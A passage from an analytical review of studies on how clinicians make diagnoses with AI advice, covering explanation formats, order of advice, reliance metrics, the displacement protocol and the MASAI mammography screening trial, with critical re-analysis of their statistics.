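Dermatologists looked more when they ended up disagreeing with the AI, both with and without explanations. Disagreement may have made them look again, or looking longer may have given them more reasons to disagree. Difficult lesions could also have caused both. The data can't distinguish these possibilities because no dermatologist recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

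Explanations added about three fixations, or less than a second of looking, which is very little time to read a sentence about projections and circumferences and then check an outlined area. Perhaps the dermatologists recognised the standard phrases at a glance, or looked less at the rest of the lesion. Fixation counts can't show which, or what the dermatologists were thinking.

The German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ), where the study's lead author works, draws a more favourable conclusion. In *explainable artificial intelligence increases the accuracy and endurance of dermatologists*, it says that explanations reduce the effort in challenging cases, and the senior author, Titus Brinker, adds that they can help prevent fatigue.

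The evidence that explanations reduced dermatologists' effort is a change in one weak correlation. Without explanations, dermatologists made slightly more fixations on lesions that their colleagues disagreed about (correlation 0.14), but with explanations the correlation was only 0.01. These figures combine two groups whose equipment recorded very different numbers of fixations, which can hide a pattern that exists in both. Within each group, the correlation with explanations was still 0.13, down from 0.24 in the webcam group and up slightly from 0.11 in the group with better equipment. A lower correlation would also mean only that effort depended less on difficulty, and average effort, as measured by fixations, went up. Each round took about ten minutes, which was too short to test endurance.

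### Radiologists and three formats of advice

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) tested 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. The study randomly assigned each participant to one kind of advice, which avoids the problem of fixed order. Participants read 20 short case descriptions, each with one or two CT or MRI images, and typed a diagnosis for each. The cases came from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

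The 24 radiologists in the control group worked without AI. The others received advice from an early-2024 version of GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. Of these, 24 saw "standard output", a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another 30 saw a differential diagnosis, a list of five possible diseases in order of likelihood with a short justification for each. The remaining 23 saw a chain-of-thought explanation that led step by step to one diagnosis.

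The researchers left GPT-4's errors in place. They generated each format with a different prompt, so GPT-4 sometimes gave different diagnoses for the same patient, and its accuracy varied between groups. The ranges in the table's last two columns cover cases where the explanation was correct and cases where it contained an error.

| Format | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over control, in points (95% interval) | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
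| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard output | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

The 12.2-point gain includes the benefit of the diagnosis itself. Step-by-step explanations added 7.2 points compared with standard output (0.3 to 14.2, P = 0.040) and 9.7 points compared with the differential diagnosis (3.2 to 16.3, P = 0.004). GPT-4 alone still did better than every group of radiologists, so none of the formats achieved complementarity.

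Practice can't explain these differences, because every group diagnosed the same 20 cases in random order. But the groups were small, and without a baseline test nobody knows whether the radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were better to begin with. Another 42 people agreed to take part but didn't finish. If long explanations made less motivated radiologists quit, those who remained may have been unusually careful.

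### Where the radiologists' gain came from

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists' improved ability to judge GPT-4's advice. LMU University Hospital's *Medical diagnoses* (2026) also reports that step-by-step explanations made physicians more likely to recognise errors. This is true in comparison with the differential diagnosis list, since radiologists followed wrong advice in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step explanations and in at least 63.3% with the list.

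Compared with standard output, the step-by-step explanations did not measurably help radiologists catch errors. Radiologists given standard output followed wrong advice in 25.0% to 30.6% of cases.

The counts below were calculated from the published percentages and group sizes. Radiologists with standard output followed correct advice in 320 of 360 cases, and those with step-by-step explanations did so in 340 of 368. The cases where they followed correct advice made up 66.7% and 73.9% of all diagnoses in their respective groups. This 7.2-point difference equals the overall advantage of step-by-step explanations, so the entire advantage came from cases where GPT-4 was right.

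Part of the advantage of step-by-step explanations came from GPT-4 itself, which diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and about 15 with standard output. The extra correct diagnosis raised the accuracy of the radiologists who saw it by roughly three or four percentage points. The rest came from the radiologists being more willing to accept correct advice.

Spitzer and colleagues tried in two ways to separate the effect of the explanation format from the correctness of GPT-4's output. When they adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step explanations as with standard output (1.1 to 2.5). When they compared only cases where all three formats were equally correct, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis, 89.6% with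 standard output and 77.6% in the control group. Step-by-step explanations no longer had a significant advantage in those cases.

This second comparison is fairer because it uses the same cases, but judging by the percentages, only eight were left. Accuracy was also so close to 100% that one format could not have done much better than another. Together, the two analyses suggest that step-by-step explanations had some effect of their own, probably smaller than 7.2 points.

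The poor result for the differential diagnosis is surprising, because doctors learn to list alternatives to avoid fixing on one diagnosis too early. When the first disease on the list was wrong, the right one was often further down, and in three of the seven such cases it was second. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases makes people less likely to think of a sixth.

The article's example shows how this could happen. A 59-year-old woman has tumours in her liver and a mass in an eye that has been blind for years. She has uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. GPT-4's list of diagnoses starts with metastatic carcinoma and doesn't include melanoma, but its step-by-step explanation gives the right diagnosis.

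That explanation is weaker than it looks. One step is headed "Pathological Confirmation", although the case description says only that surgeons removed the eye to obtain tissue and gives no result. A radiologist could catch this by rereading the description. But most of the other steps repeat findings from the description, so checking them would show only that GPT-4 had read the case. This may be why errors in the explanations made little difference to how often radiologists followed correct advice. With step-by-step explanations, they followed it in 90.8% of cases when the explanation was correct and 94.0% when it was not.

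### Clinical terms, expertise or more information

The explanations in both studies used the specialists' own diagnostic terms, which might have made them quicker to understand and easier to compare with the image. But the terms can't be the whole reason for the gains, because the 2024 melanoma study used the same list of features without a significant gain, and GPT-4's standard output also described findings in medical language.

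Expertise may matter because a specialist can check whether a claimed feature is there. This would fit the verification account and the opposite result in Xu and colleagues' experiment, where primary care physicians did worst with written rationales. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more dermoscopy experience gained slightly more from explanations (correlation 0.20), and those who rarely used dermoscopy lost the most accuracy.

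Other results don't fit this pattern. In the eye-tracking study, the gain had almost no correlation with years of experience (r = −0.08), although years may be a poor measure of skill in dermoscopy. Radiologists diagnosing cases from their own subspecialty gained 13.0 points over the control group with step-by-step explanations and 7.9 with standard output. That 5.1-point difference is no larger than the difference across all radiologists and cases.

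In an earlier chest X-ray study, by contrast, annotated advice significantly improved the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians but helped radiologists only slightly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. Specialists may be better at checking explanations but have less to gain from them, because they make fewer mistakes that an explanation could correct.

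Specialists can be fairly selective about accepting an AI's answers when they have something to check, such as cited sources. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment with CORA, physicians switched to its answer in 64.3% of cases where it was right and they had been wrong, and in 35.4% of cases where it was wrong and they had been right. Their own knowledge may explain this difference as well as the sources do.

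The extra information in explanations may also have raised accuracy, though the amount of text doesn't seem to matter much. GPT-4's differential diagnoses helped least even though they were the longest advice, averaging 209 words, compared with 189 for step-by-step explanations and 63 for standard output. The newer melanoma system also had better results than the old one while showing fewer features.

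Decision time is harder to rule out as a cause of the higher accuracy. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for decision time and the length of advice and answers, the advantage of step-by-step explanations over standard output shrank from 7.2 points to 2.5. This adjustment may remove part of the explanations' real effect, because the formats differ partly in length and a useful explanation might work by making people think for longer.

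In the eye-tracking study, the explanation may also have contained new information about the lesion. The 2024 system derived its diagnosis from the features it detected. To improve accuracy, the researchers gave the newer network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features. The features therefore reflect less faithfully how the network reached the diagnosis, but they can serve as a partly independent second opinion. A dermatologist who sees "melanoma" next to an unconvincing feature has an added reason to hesitate.

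Explanations may simply have made specialists more willing to agree with an AI that was usually right. The radiologists' gain over standard output and the gain among the 25 dermatologists with the dedicated eye tracker both fit this well. If so, the benefit depends on the AI staying accurate, and anything else that raised agreement would work as well.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could test these possibilities by giving everyone the same AI diagnosis of the same lesion and changing only what comes with it. Dermatologists and primary care physicians would first diagnose each image alone. They would then see the AI's diagnosis in one of five forms:

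- with nothing else
- with a feature in dermatologists' terms, outlined on the image
- with the same feature and outline in everyday words
- with general facts about the disease, at the same length
- with a feature in dermatologists' terms that the lesion doesn't have

The researchers would rotate the images through the five forms, as Kayser and colleagues did, so that neither practice nor easy images could favour any one form. Each possible cause would produce a different pattern.

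| Cause of the benefit | What the results should show |
| --- | --- |
| Familiar terms | Dermatologists do better with their own terms than with everyday words |
| Ability to check | Real features help dermatologists more than primary care physicians, and dermatologists discount the false ones |
| Information about the lesion | Real features help in either wording, and general facts don't |
| More text or time | General facts help as much as real features |
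| Greater agreement | Even false features make people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong |

Several causes could operate together, so the researchers would need to estimate how much each contributes. They should also use the same set of diagnoses for every format, instead of generating a new set for each, as Spitzer and colleagues did.

If results varied between dermatologists as much as in the eye-tracking study, the experiment would need about 95 dermatologists, each diagnosing 16 images in both forms, to detect a difference of 2.8 points between two of the forms. The difference between clinical terms and everyday words might be only half that, and detecting it would take about 375 dermatologists.

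At its usual accuracy, the AI would also get only about two of the sixteen images wrong. The researchers would have to add more images and spread them over several sessions, because participants in Chanda and colleagues' pilot study became tired after about 20.

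## Order of advice and its influence across several clinical studies

A hospital that installs a diagnostic AI has to decide when clinicians see its advice. In a human-first protocol, the clinician records a diagnosis, sees the AI's output, and then confirms or changes her diagnosis. In an AI-first protocol, she sees the output together with the case and decides once. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) found in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* that doctors were more accurate with the AI-first protocol, although human-first sounds safer because doctors have to think for themselves before the AI can sway them.

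### Knee scans and ECGs

In one of the article's two experiments, 12 Italian radiologists looked for abnormalities in 240 knee MRI scans. They read 120 scans AI-first and 120 human-first, and in half of each set the AI's diagnosis came with a Grad-CAM heat map. The researchers simulated the AI and set its accuracy at 80%.

In the other experiment, 44 cardiology residents and specialists diagnosed 20 ECGs, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The simulated AI was right on 70% of them. The researchers randomly assigned 21 readers to the human-first protocol and 23 to the AI-first protocol. After responding to the advice, all readers saw an explanation and could revise their diagnosis. Readers thought the explanations came from the AI, but a cardiologist had written them. Some 40% of the explanations were wrong or not fully relevant. The first five cases all had correct advice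 and a correct explanation, which may have given readers a good impression of the AI.

| Readers | No AI | Human-first, advice only | Human-first, explanation | AI-first, advice only | AI-first, explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee, lower expertise | 77% | 84% | 73% | 81% | 83% |
| Knee, higher expertise | 81% | 85% | 80% | 85% | 86% |
| ECG, novices | 45% | 63% | 67% | 83% | 82% |
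| ECG, experts | 66% | 68% | 69% | 82% | 82% |

Accuracy was significantly higher with the AI-first protocol for both the knee scans (P = 0.033) and the ECGs (P < 0.001). Cabitza and colleagues had expected early advice to bias readers, and they offer two conjectures about why it helped. Doctors who have recorded a diagnosis may become attached to it and discount the AI's advice even when it is right. Advice that comes first may also replace the doctor's gut feeling, so she can examine the advice more critically.

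Explanations made no significant difference overall in either experiment. With the human-first protocol, however, the radiologists were much less accurate on the knee scans that came with heat maps. Cabitza and colleagues use the term "white-box paradox" for cases where explanations have no effect or a harmful one, because explaining a "black box" system should help its users.

### Harder scans in the heat map condition

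The heat maps probably did not cause the fall in accuracy. The radiologists read different scans with and without them, and a later analysis makes it possible to work out how well they did on each set before they saw any advice.

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the human-first radiologists changed their diagnoses and how often the changes were for the better. With heat maps, the less expert radiologists changed 8% of their diagnoses. Slightly more of these changes corrected a wrong diagnosis than replaced a right one, so accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point. Subtracting each group's net gain from its final accuracy gives the accuracy of its first diagnoses.

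| Human-first scans | First diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower expertise, no heat map | 82% | 84% |
| Lower expertise, heat map | 72% | 73% |
| Higher expertise, no heat map | 85% | 85% |
| Higher expertise, heat map | 79% | 80% |

The radiologists were already 10 and 6 points less accurate on the heat map scans before they saw a heat map, so those scans must have been harder. Compared with their first diagnoses, the radiologists' accuracy rose by about 1 point with or without heat maps.

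Harder scans could also explain the effect of order in this experiment. Without heat maps, the human-first protocol was slightly more accurate than the AI-first one (about 85% against 84%, averaged over all 12 radiologists). AI-first was more accurate overall only because of the scans with heat maps, where its accuracy was 85%, against 78% for human-first. Nobody recorded a first diagnosis for the AI-first scans, so we cannot check whether they were easier.

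The ECG experiment doesn't have this problem, because both groups read the same 20 ECGs. Explanations raised accuracy by 4 points for novices and 1 point for experts in the human-first group, and had no effect in the AI-first group. This fits the milder claim of the white-box paradox, that explanations have little effect. But readers always saw the explanation after the advice, so the small gains could come from a second chance to think.

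### Harm from wrong advice and a gain overall

In Xu and colleagues' skin study, lay people deferred to the AI more often when its advice came first, and the preprint reports worse outcomes with this order when the AI was wrong. Showing the advice first could still be more accurate overall, because deferring more often helps when only the AI is right and hurts when only the person is right. The overall effect depends on which kind of case is more common.

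The table estimates both shares from the accuracy of the users and the AI, on the assumption that their errors are independent.

| Users | Only the AI right | Only the user right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECG novices | 39% | 14% |
| ECG experts | 24% | 20% |
| Lay people judging moles | 25% | 12% |
| Knee radiologists | 16% | 16% |

If showing advice first made users follow the AI in an extra 10% of each kind of disagreement, ECG novices would gain 3.9 points and lose 1.4, so they would do better overall but worse when the AI is wrong. For the knee radiologists, the gain and loss would be equal.

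Following the AI more can't fully explain the ECG result, though. A novice who accepted all the advice would be right 70% of the time, but the AI-first novices reached 83%. Even if they were right whenever the AI was, they must have been right in at least 43% of the cases where it was wrong. Unaided novices scored 45% over all cases. The AI-first novices would therefore have had to accept nearly all the correct advice, with the incorrect advice barely lowering their accuracy.

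The AI's errors may have been easy to spot, or the AI-first group may have had better readers by chance. The researchers balanced the groups for expertise, but the AI-first readers never diagnosed an ECG without the AI, so their unaided accuracy is unknown.

For experts, the two studies are easier to reconcile. The AI-first experts scored 82%, so they must have been right in at least 40% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Experts scored 66% without the AI, so wrong advice could have harmed their decisions considerably even though the protocol raised their overall accuracy. Cabitza and colleagues report reliance patterns only for the human-first groups, so their results don't establish whether wrong advice harmed the AI-first experts this much.

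They still recommend the human-first protocol when a hospital introduces an AI, and again at regular intervals, because only the diagnoses clinicians make before seeing the AI's advice show whether they are losing their skills or giving up correct answers. A hospital could do this by using the AI-first protocol on most days and the human-first protocol on a random sample of cases.

### Alignment, appropriate reliance and influence

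Campagner and colleagues distinguish how often the final decision matches the AI's (alignment) from the AI's effect on the decision. They propose more than a dozen measures, three of which matter most here.

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans as normal or abnormal, first alone and then with an AI's advice. She is right on 70 scans at first, and the AI is right on 80.

| First diagnosis | Scans | After the advice | Counts as appropriate reliance |
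| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 60 | She keeps her diagnosis, and is more confident in 20 | 20 |
| AI right, radiologist wrong | 20 | She switches in 8 | 8 |
| AI wrong, radiologist right | 10 | She keeps her diagnosis in 8 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 10 | She keeps her diagnosis, and is less confident in 4 | 4 |

Her final diagnosis matches the AI's on 80 scans, so alignment is 80%. Her accuracy rises from 70% to 76%.

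Appropriate reliance is the share of all cases in which the user responds well to the AI's advice. These include cases where the user switches to a right answer or keeps one when the AI is wrong. When the user and the AI agree from the start, Campagner and colleagues look at the user's confidence, which should rise if both are right and fall if both are wrong. Here, appropriate reliance is 40%.

The influence index measures how far the advice moved a clinician towards the AI, whether or not the AI was right. If she and the AI each call half of 100 scans abnormal, they would agree on about 50 by chance. Before the advice, her diagnoses match the AI's on 70 scans, which is 20 of the 50 possible matches beyond chance, or 0.40. After the advice, they match on 80, or 0.60. The influence index is the difference, 0.20.

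Appropriate influence compares appropriate reliance with the level one would expect if the advice had no effect:

appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − appropriate reliance) / (1 − expected appropriate reliance)

If the expected level is 50%, the result is 1 − 0.60/0.50, or −0.20. A negative value is supposed to mean that she relied on the AI less appropriately than expected by chance.

That result seems harsh, given that the AI corrected a net six of her errors. It comes from the 40 scans that she and the AI both got right but on which her confidence didn't rise. If her confidence had risen on all 60 scans that both got right, appropriate reliance would be 80% and appropriate influence 0.60, with every diagnosis unchanged. But a radiologist who is already certain of a correct diagnosis can't become more certain. The expected level also assumes that confidence always goes up or down, with equal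 probability, whereas people often leave their rating where it was. Appropriate influence is therefore a poor guide to whether patients benefit.

### Results from four studies

Campagner and colleagues applied the measures to the knee and ECG data and to two more studies. In one, orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays. In the other, specialists and trainees looked for bleeding and inflammation in short endoscopy videos of the gut. All the data came from human-first protocols, so this analysis can't compare orders of advice.

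| | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians | 12 | 21 | 7 | 274 |
| Final decision matched the AI | 71% | 79% | 72% | 81% |
| Changed diagnosis | 6% | 10% | 24% | 8% |
| Appropriate reliance | 28% | 52% | 46% | 51% |
| Appropriate influence | −0.59 | 0.04 | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The article reports a total of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, but the four groups it describes add up to 314 people. About 12,000 of the decisions come from the endoscopy study, so the article's averages across all four studies mostly reflect endoscopy.

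Alignment was nearly the same in the knee study (71%) and the spine study (72%). But the orthopaedists changed their diagnosis four times as often as the radiologists, so much more of their agreement with the AI was due to its advice. A hospital that monitored only alignment would miss this difference.

The radiologists mostly stuck to their first diagnosis. Campagner and colleagues measure this with a ratio of odds they call self-anchoring bias, which is above 1 when clinicians reject correct advice more often than they switch to it. The ratio was 6.94 for knee scans, 1.90 for endoscopy, 0.96 for ECGs and 0.20 for spine X-rays. These results support the conjecture that doctors become attached to a recorded diagnosis, at least in radiology, but showing that recording the diagnosis was the cause would require a group that read the same scans with the AI's advice shown first.

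The knee radiologists' appropriate influence of −0.59 is by far the worst of the four, and it shows the problem with the measure. They and the AI agreed on the right diagnosis in about 65% of cases, and their final diagnoses were right about 80% of the time. Their appropriate reliance was only 28% because most of the correct agreements came without a rise in confidence and so did not count. The less confident radiologists, who had more room to gain confidence, scored 50% when they saw advice without heat maps.

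Advice with high influence doesn't always improve decisions. In the spine study, orthopaedists with low confidence had an influence index of 0.46, the highest of any group, yet they made slightly more changes for the worse than for the better.

Changes in accuracy are easier to interpret. They can be calculated by multiplying how often clinicians changed their diagnosis by the net share of changes for the better. The gain is about 9 percentage points for spine X-rays, 3 for endoscopy and 1 for knee scans. According to the article, the AI avoids one error for every 19 knee scans, but a gain of about 1 point means one avoided error in roughly 90 scans. The figure of 19 comes from a formula that divides the gain by how much readers differ in accuracy, so it doesn't count avoided errors directly.

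Campagner and colleagues recommend a type of AI for each kind of user. For instance, they suggest advice without explanations for ECG novices and no AI at all for orthopaedists with low confidence. These recommendations are premature. Splitting seven orthopaedists by confidence leaves only three or four people in each group. The confidence intervals for alignment are also implausibly narrow. In the spine study they are often about 1 point wide, but 84 decisions would normally give a margin of error of about 9 points in each direction. The researchers acknowledge that they did not correct for testing many measures and subgroups.

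They also conclude that explanations made clinicians stick more to their first diagnoses. But in the knee study, the ratios with and without heat maps have widely overlapping intervals. In the ECG study, readers saw the explanation after the advice, so most of those who would accept correct advice had already done so. The remaining cases were those in which readers had just rejected it, which makes the explanations look worse than they were.

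### Keeping the AI's advice from the clinician

In a third kind of protocol, displacement, clinicians never see the AI's output. One clinician makes a diagnosis, and it stands if the AI agrees. If the AI disagrees, a second clinician diagnoses the case without seeing either opinion, and the majority diagnosis is used. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, estimated how well this would work by combining diagnoses that clinicians had already made in the same four lines of research.

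| | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Human-first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| AI-first | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Displacement | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Some figures differ from those in the earlier articles, partly because the numbers of participants differ. For example, the 2025 article lists 14 knee radiologists instead of 12 and 16 orthopaedists instead of 7.

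Displacement had the highest accuracy in three of the four studies, though its lead over the human-first protocol for spine X-rays was not significant. It did badly on ECGs, where the second opinion came from readers who were right only 54% of the time.

If errors are independent, its accuracy depends only on the accuracy of the clinicians, H, and of the AI, p:

A = Hp + (1 − H)pH + H(1 − p)H

The formula's three terms are the chances that the first clinician and the AI are both right, that the second clinician sides with a correct AI, and that she sides with a correct first clinician. With H at 76% and p at 80%, the formula gives 87%, which matches the knee study. For endoscopy, it predicted 89% but the simulation gave 85%, probably because the same videos tend to be difficult for both clinicians and the AI.

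Much of the benefit comes from adding people. Three radiologists who were each right 76% of the time would reach 85% by majority vote without an AI, if their errors were independent. A fair test would compare displacement with other uses of the same clinician time, such as giving the AI's advice to both clinicians in the disputed cases. In the knee study, the AI disagreed with the first diagnosis in about a third of cases, so displacement would require about 1.3 diagnoses per scan.

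Displacement should, however, be fairly robust to AI errors. By the same formula, if the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, the accuracy of the knee diagnoses would fall from 87% to 80%. If the AI were right only half the time, their accuracy would be 76%, the same as for one radiologist alone. A persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis couldn't do any harm, because nobody would read it. But the AI also couldn't alert a radiologist to something she had missed, and the second radiologist might miss it too. No clinician in these studies has yet worked under this protocol, and people might diagnose differently if they knew that a colleague would check the doubtful cases.

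### Pooled evidence

Several of the groups in these four studies beat both the unaided clinicians and the AI, which most experiments don't find. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval for the difference: −0.39 to −0.07).

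Combinations of people and AI outperformed the better of the two when people were more accurate than the AI, and fell short when the AI was more accurate. The human-first results for ECGs and endoscopy fit this pattern, since in both cases the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and the pair did worse than the AI alone. AI-first ECG readers were an exception.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats the analysis with AI agents, which search for new experiments, extract the results and update the estimate with little human involvement. The new estimate is −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The two intervals overlap a lot, so this isn't good evidence that combinations have become worse. If the gap did widen, this may be because AI systems have improved and people now hold them back more often.

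Both analyses cover many kinds of task, so their results don't give an average for medicine. A doctor and an AI together can also do worse than the better of the two alone but still much better than the doctor alone, as the human-first ECG novices show.

Reviews differ on how often explanations help in medicine. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that performance improved in five of the 13 studies that measured it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports positive effects on diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies and no significant change in four.

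The second count probably overstates what explanations contribute. It includes comparisons of clinicians before and after they received AI support, such as a study of neurosurgical diagnosis in which accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when clinicians used an AI that provided heat maps. The AI's diagnosis could have produced that gain without any explanation. The review also includes measures of agreement between clinicians and the AI, which can rise while accuracy falls. The first review is more informative because it compares AI support that includes explanations with the same kind of support without them. But both figures count studies, so they give a small study as much weight as a large one and don't show how big the effects were.

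The reviews also differ on trust. In the imaging review, explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, trust and similar attitudes rose in four studies, fell in three and stayed the same in three. Some of the falls occurred when the AI explained wrong advice, which is when trust ought to fall. Reviewers who count every increase in trust as a success would score those studies as failures.

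For some uses of medical AI, we have no results to pool on how explanations affect decisions. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* examined 20 studies of AI for scans done at the patient's side, often by staff who aren't imaging specialists. Fifteen studies didn't mention explainability, and only two showed explanations to the people using the system. None tested whether explanations changed a clinical decision.

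## Measuring dyads in routine care

In almost all of these experiments, clinicians judged images or written cases, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. The researchers knew the right answer to every case in advance and could choose how often the AI would be wrong, but a hospital measuring how well its own clinicians decide with an AI has neither advantage.

AI errors are usually rarer in clinics than in experiments. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, 12 of 40 AI ratings were wrong, which according to *Augmentation or erosion?* is a far higher error rate than in systems that hospitals use. Clinicians who seldom see an error may also look less carefully for the next one. But hospitals can't take a low error rate for granted. The review cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had tested it independently. It missed two-thirds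 of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge how accurate the model was overall.

The reference standard is also incomplete. Suppose a dermatologist using an AI sees 1,000 lesions, 50 of them melanomas, and removes 100, including 40 of the melanomas. Pathologists examine only those 100. Based on their reports alone, her sensitivity is 100% and her specificity 0%, while the true figures are 80% and about 94%. The ten missed melanomas are discovered months or years later, perhaps at another hospital. Conditional accuracy is also affected, because if the AI's output is "melanoma" and she overrules it and leaves the lesion alone, no pathologist will determine which of them was right.

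Clinicians in a real clinic also know that a mistake can harm someone and that they may have to answer for it. This might make them check the AI more carefully or follow it to protect themselves. The law doesn't clearly favour either response. A clinician who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, according to the same review, and one who rejects a right recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information.

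### How MASAI's radiologists worked with the AI

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) compared this standard with a process in which an AI's risk score determined how many radiologists read them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of the two processes. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the protocol and reports on the first 80,000 women.

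The AI, a commercial system called Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which the radiologists could see on their worklists and next to the images. For scores of 8 and above, they read the images once without further help and then again with marks on the suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the examinations with a score of 10, and the second could see the first one's assessment. The table covers the women in the AI group, except for 306 whose images the AI failed to score.

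| Risk score | Women | Radiologists | AI information | Cancers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | Score | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Score, then marks | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Score, then marks | 208 |

Cancers with low scores are the AI errors that matter most here, and they are very rare. At the rate in the table, a radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year would find one about every 16 months, so her whole career would not provide enough cases to measure how well she handles these errors.

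MASAI's designers wanted to use automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated system, which many experiments treat purely as a danger. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women for further tests when they knew a woman's risk was low, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high.

For the roughly 1% of examinations with the highest risk, the researchers told radiologists to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 189 of these 490 women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. They overruled the AI's strongest warning for the other 301. Whether they were right depends on how many of those 301 later turned out to have cancer, which nobody could know at the time of this early analysis.

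Another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's results from the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the AI served as an independent third reader and could send an examination to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. This design limits automation bias when radiologists first read the images, but it requires two radiologists for every woman, so it can't reduce their workload as MASAI did.

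### Cancers found and cancers missed

In the safety analysis, radiologists found 244 cancers among 39,996 women screened with the AI and 203 among 40,024 women screened with standard reading (P = 0.052). They recalled 617 women without cancer with the AI and 614 with standard reading, 1.5% of each group. They made 44.3% fewer readings with the AI, but Lång and colleagues did not measure how much time this saved.

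They concluded that the process was safe because it found more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women, the minimum they had set in advance. That minimum was low for a screening programme that usually finds about 5 per 1,000, and a process that found only 4 would also have passed.

A better test is how many interval cancers each group had. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report them for all the women in the trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the table come from an analysis of the same women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

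| | With the AI | Standard reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate with the AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit of that interval is just below 1.20, the highest ratio the researchers had decided in advance to accept. The result makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely, but it doesn't show that the AI reduced them. Not every interval cancer is a radiologist's mistake. In earlier studies, only about 20–30% had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

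The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (P = 0.031), but it is hard to interpret. The sensitivity figures match the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. This sum was about 8.0 per 1,000 women with the AI and 6.8 with standard reading. Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have started with roughly the same number of cancers. Most of the extra cancers that radiologists found with the AI therefore did not correspond to interval cancers in the standard-reading group.

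Some of those counterparts may be slow-growing cancers that radiologists will find in the next round. Others might never have caused harm. Both possibilities raise the calculated sensitivity, even though finding a harmless cancer leads to unnecessary treatment. The safety analysis gives some reason for concern, because radiologists found 60 in situ cancers (cancers that have not spread into surrounding tissue) with the AI and 38 without it. Data on deaths from breast cancer would help to settle the matter, but MASAI did not measure them.

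Lång and colleagues infer from the unchanged false-positive rate that the AI did not cause harmful automation bias. This inference is weak because, as they note, a single reader raises fewer false alarms than two, so the rate should have fallen when one radiologist read 92% of the examinations. The AI's marks and warnings may have caused some false alarms that offset the expected fall.

The false-positive rate also can't show whether low scores led radiologists to overlook cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a small eye-tracking experiment in which ten British screening radiologists read 60 examinations with and without an AI. Their median sensitivity for the cancers that the AI missed was 71% alone and 39% with the AI. MASAI's interval-cancer results are reassuring about the process as a whole, but they don't separate women with low scores from women with high ones.

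### No comparison of explanations

MASAI randomised women to a whole reading process, so the results show how well AI triage, risk scores, marks and fewer radiologists work together, but not how much each contributed. The trial had no group read by one radiologist without AI, and none read by the AI alone, so it can't show complementarity.

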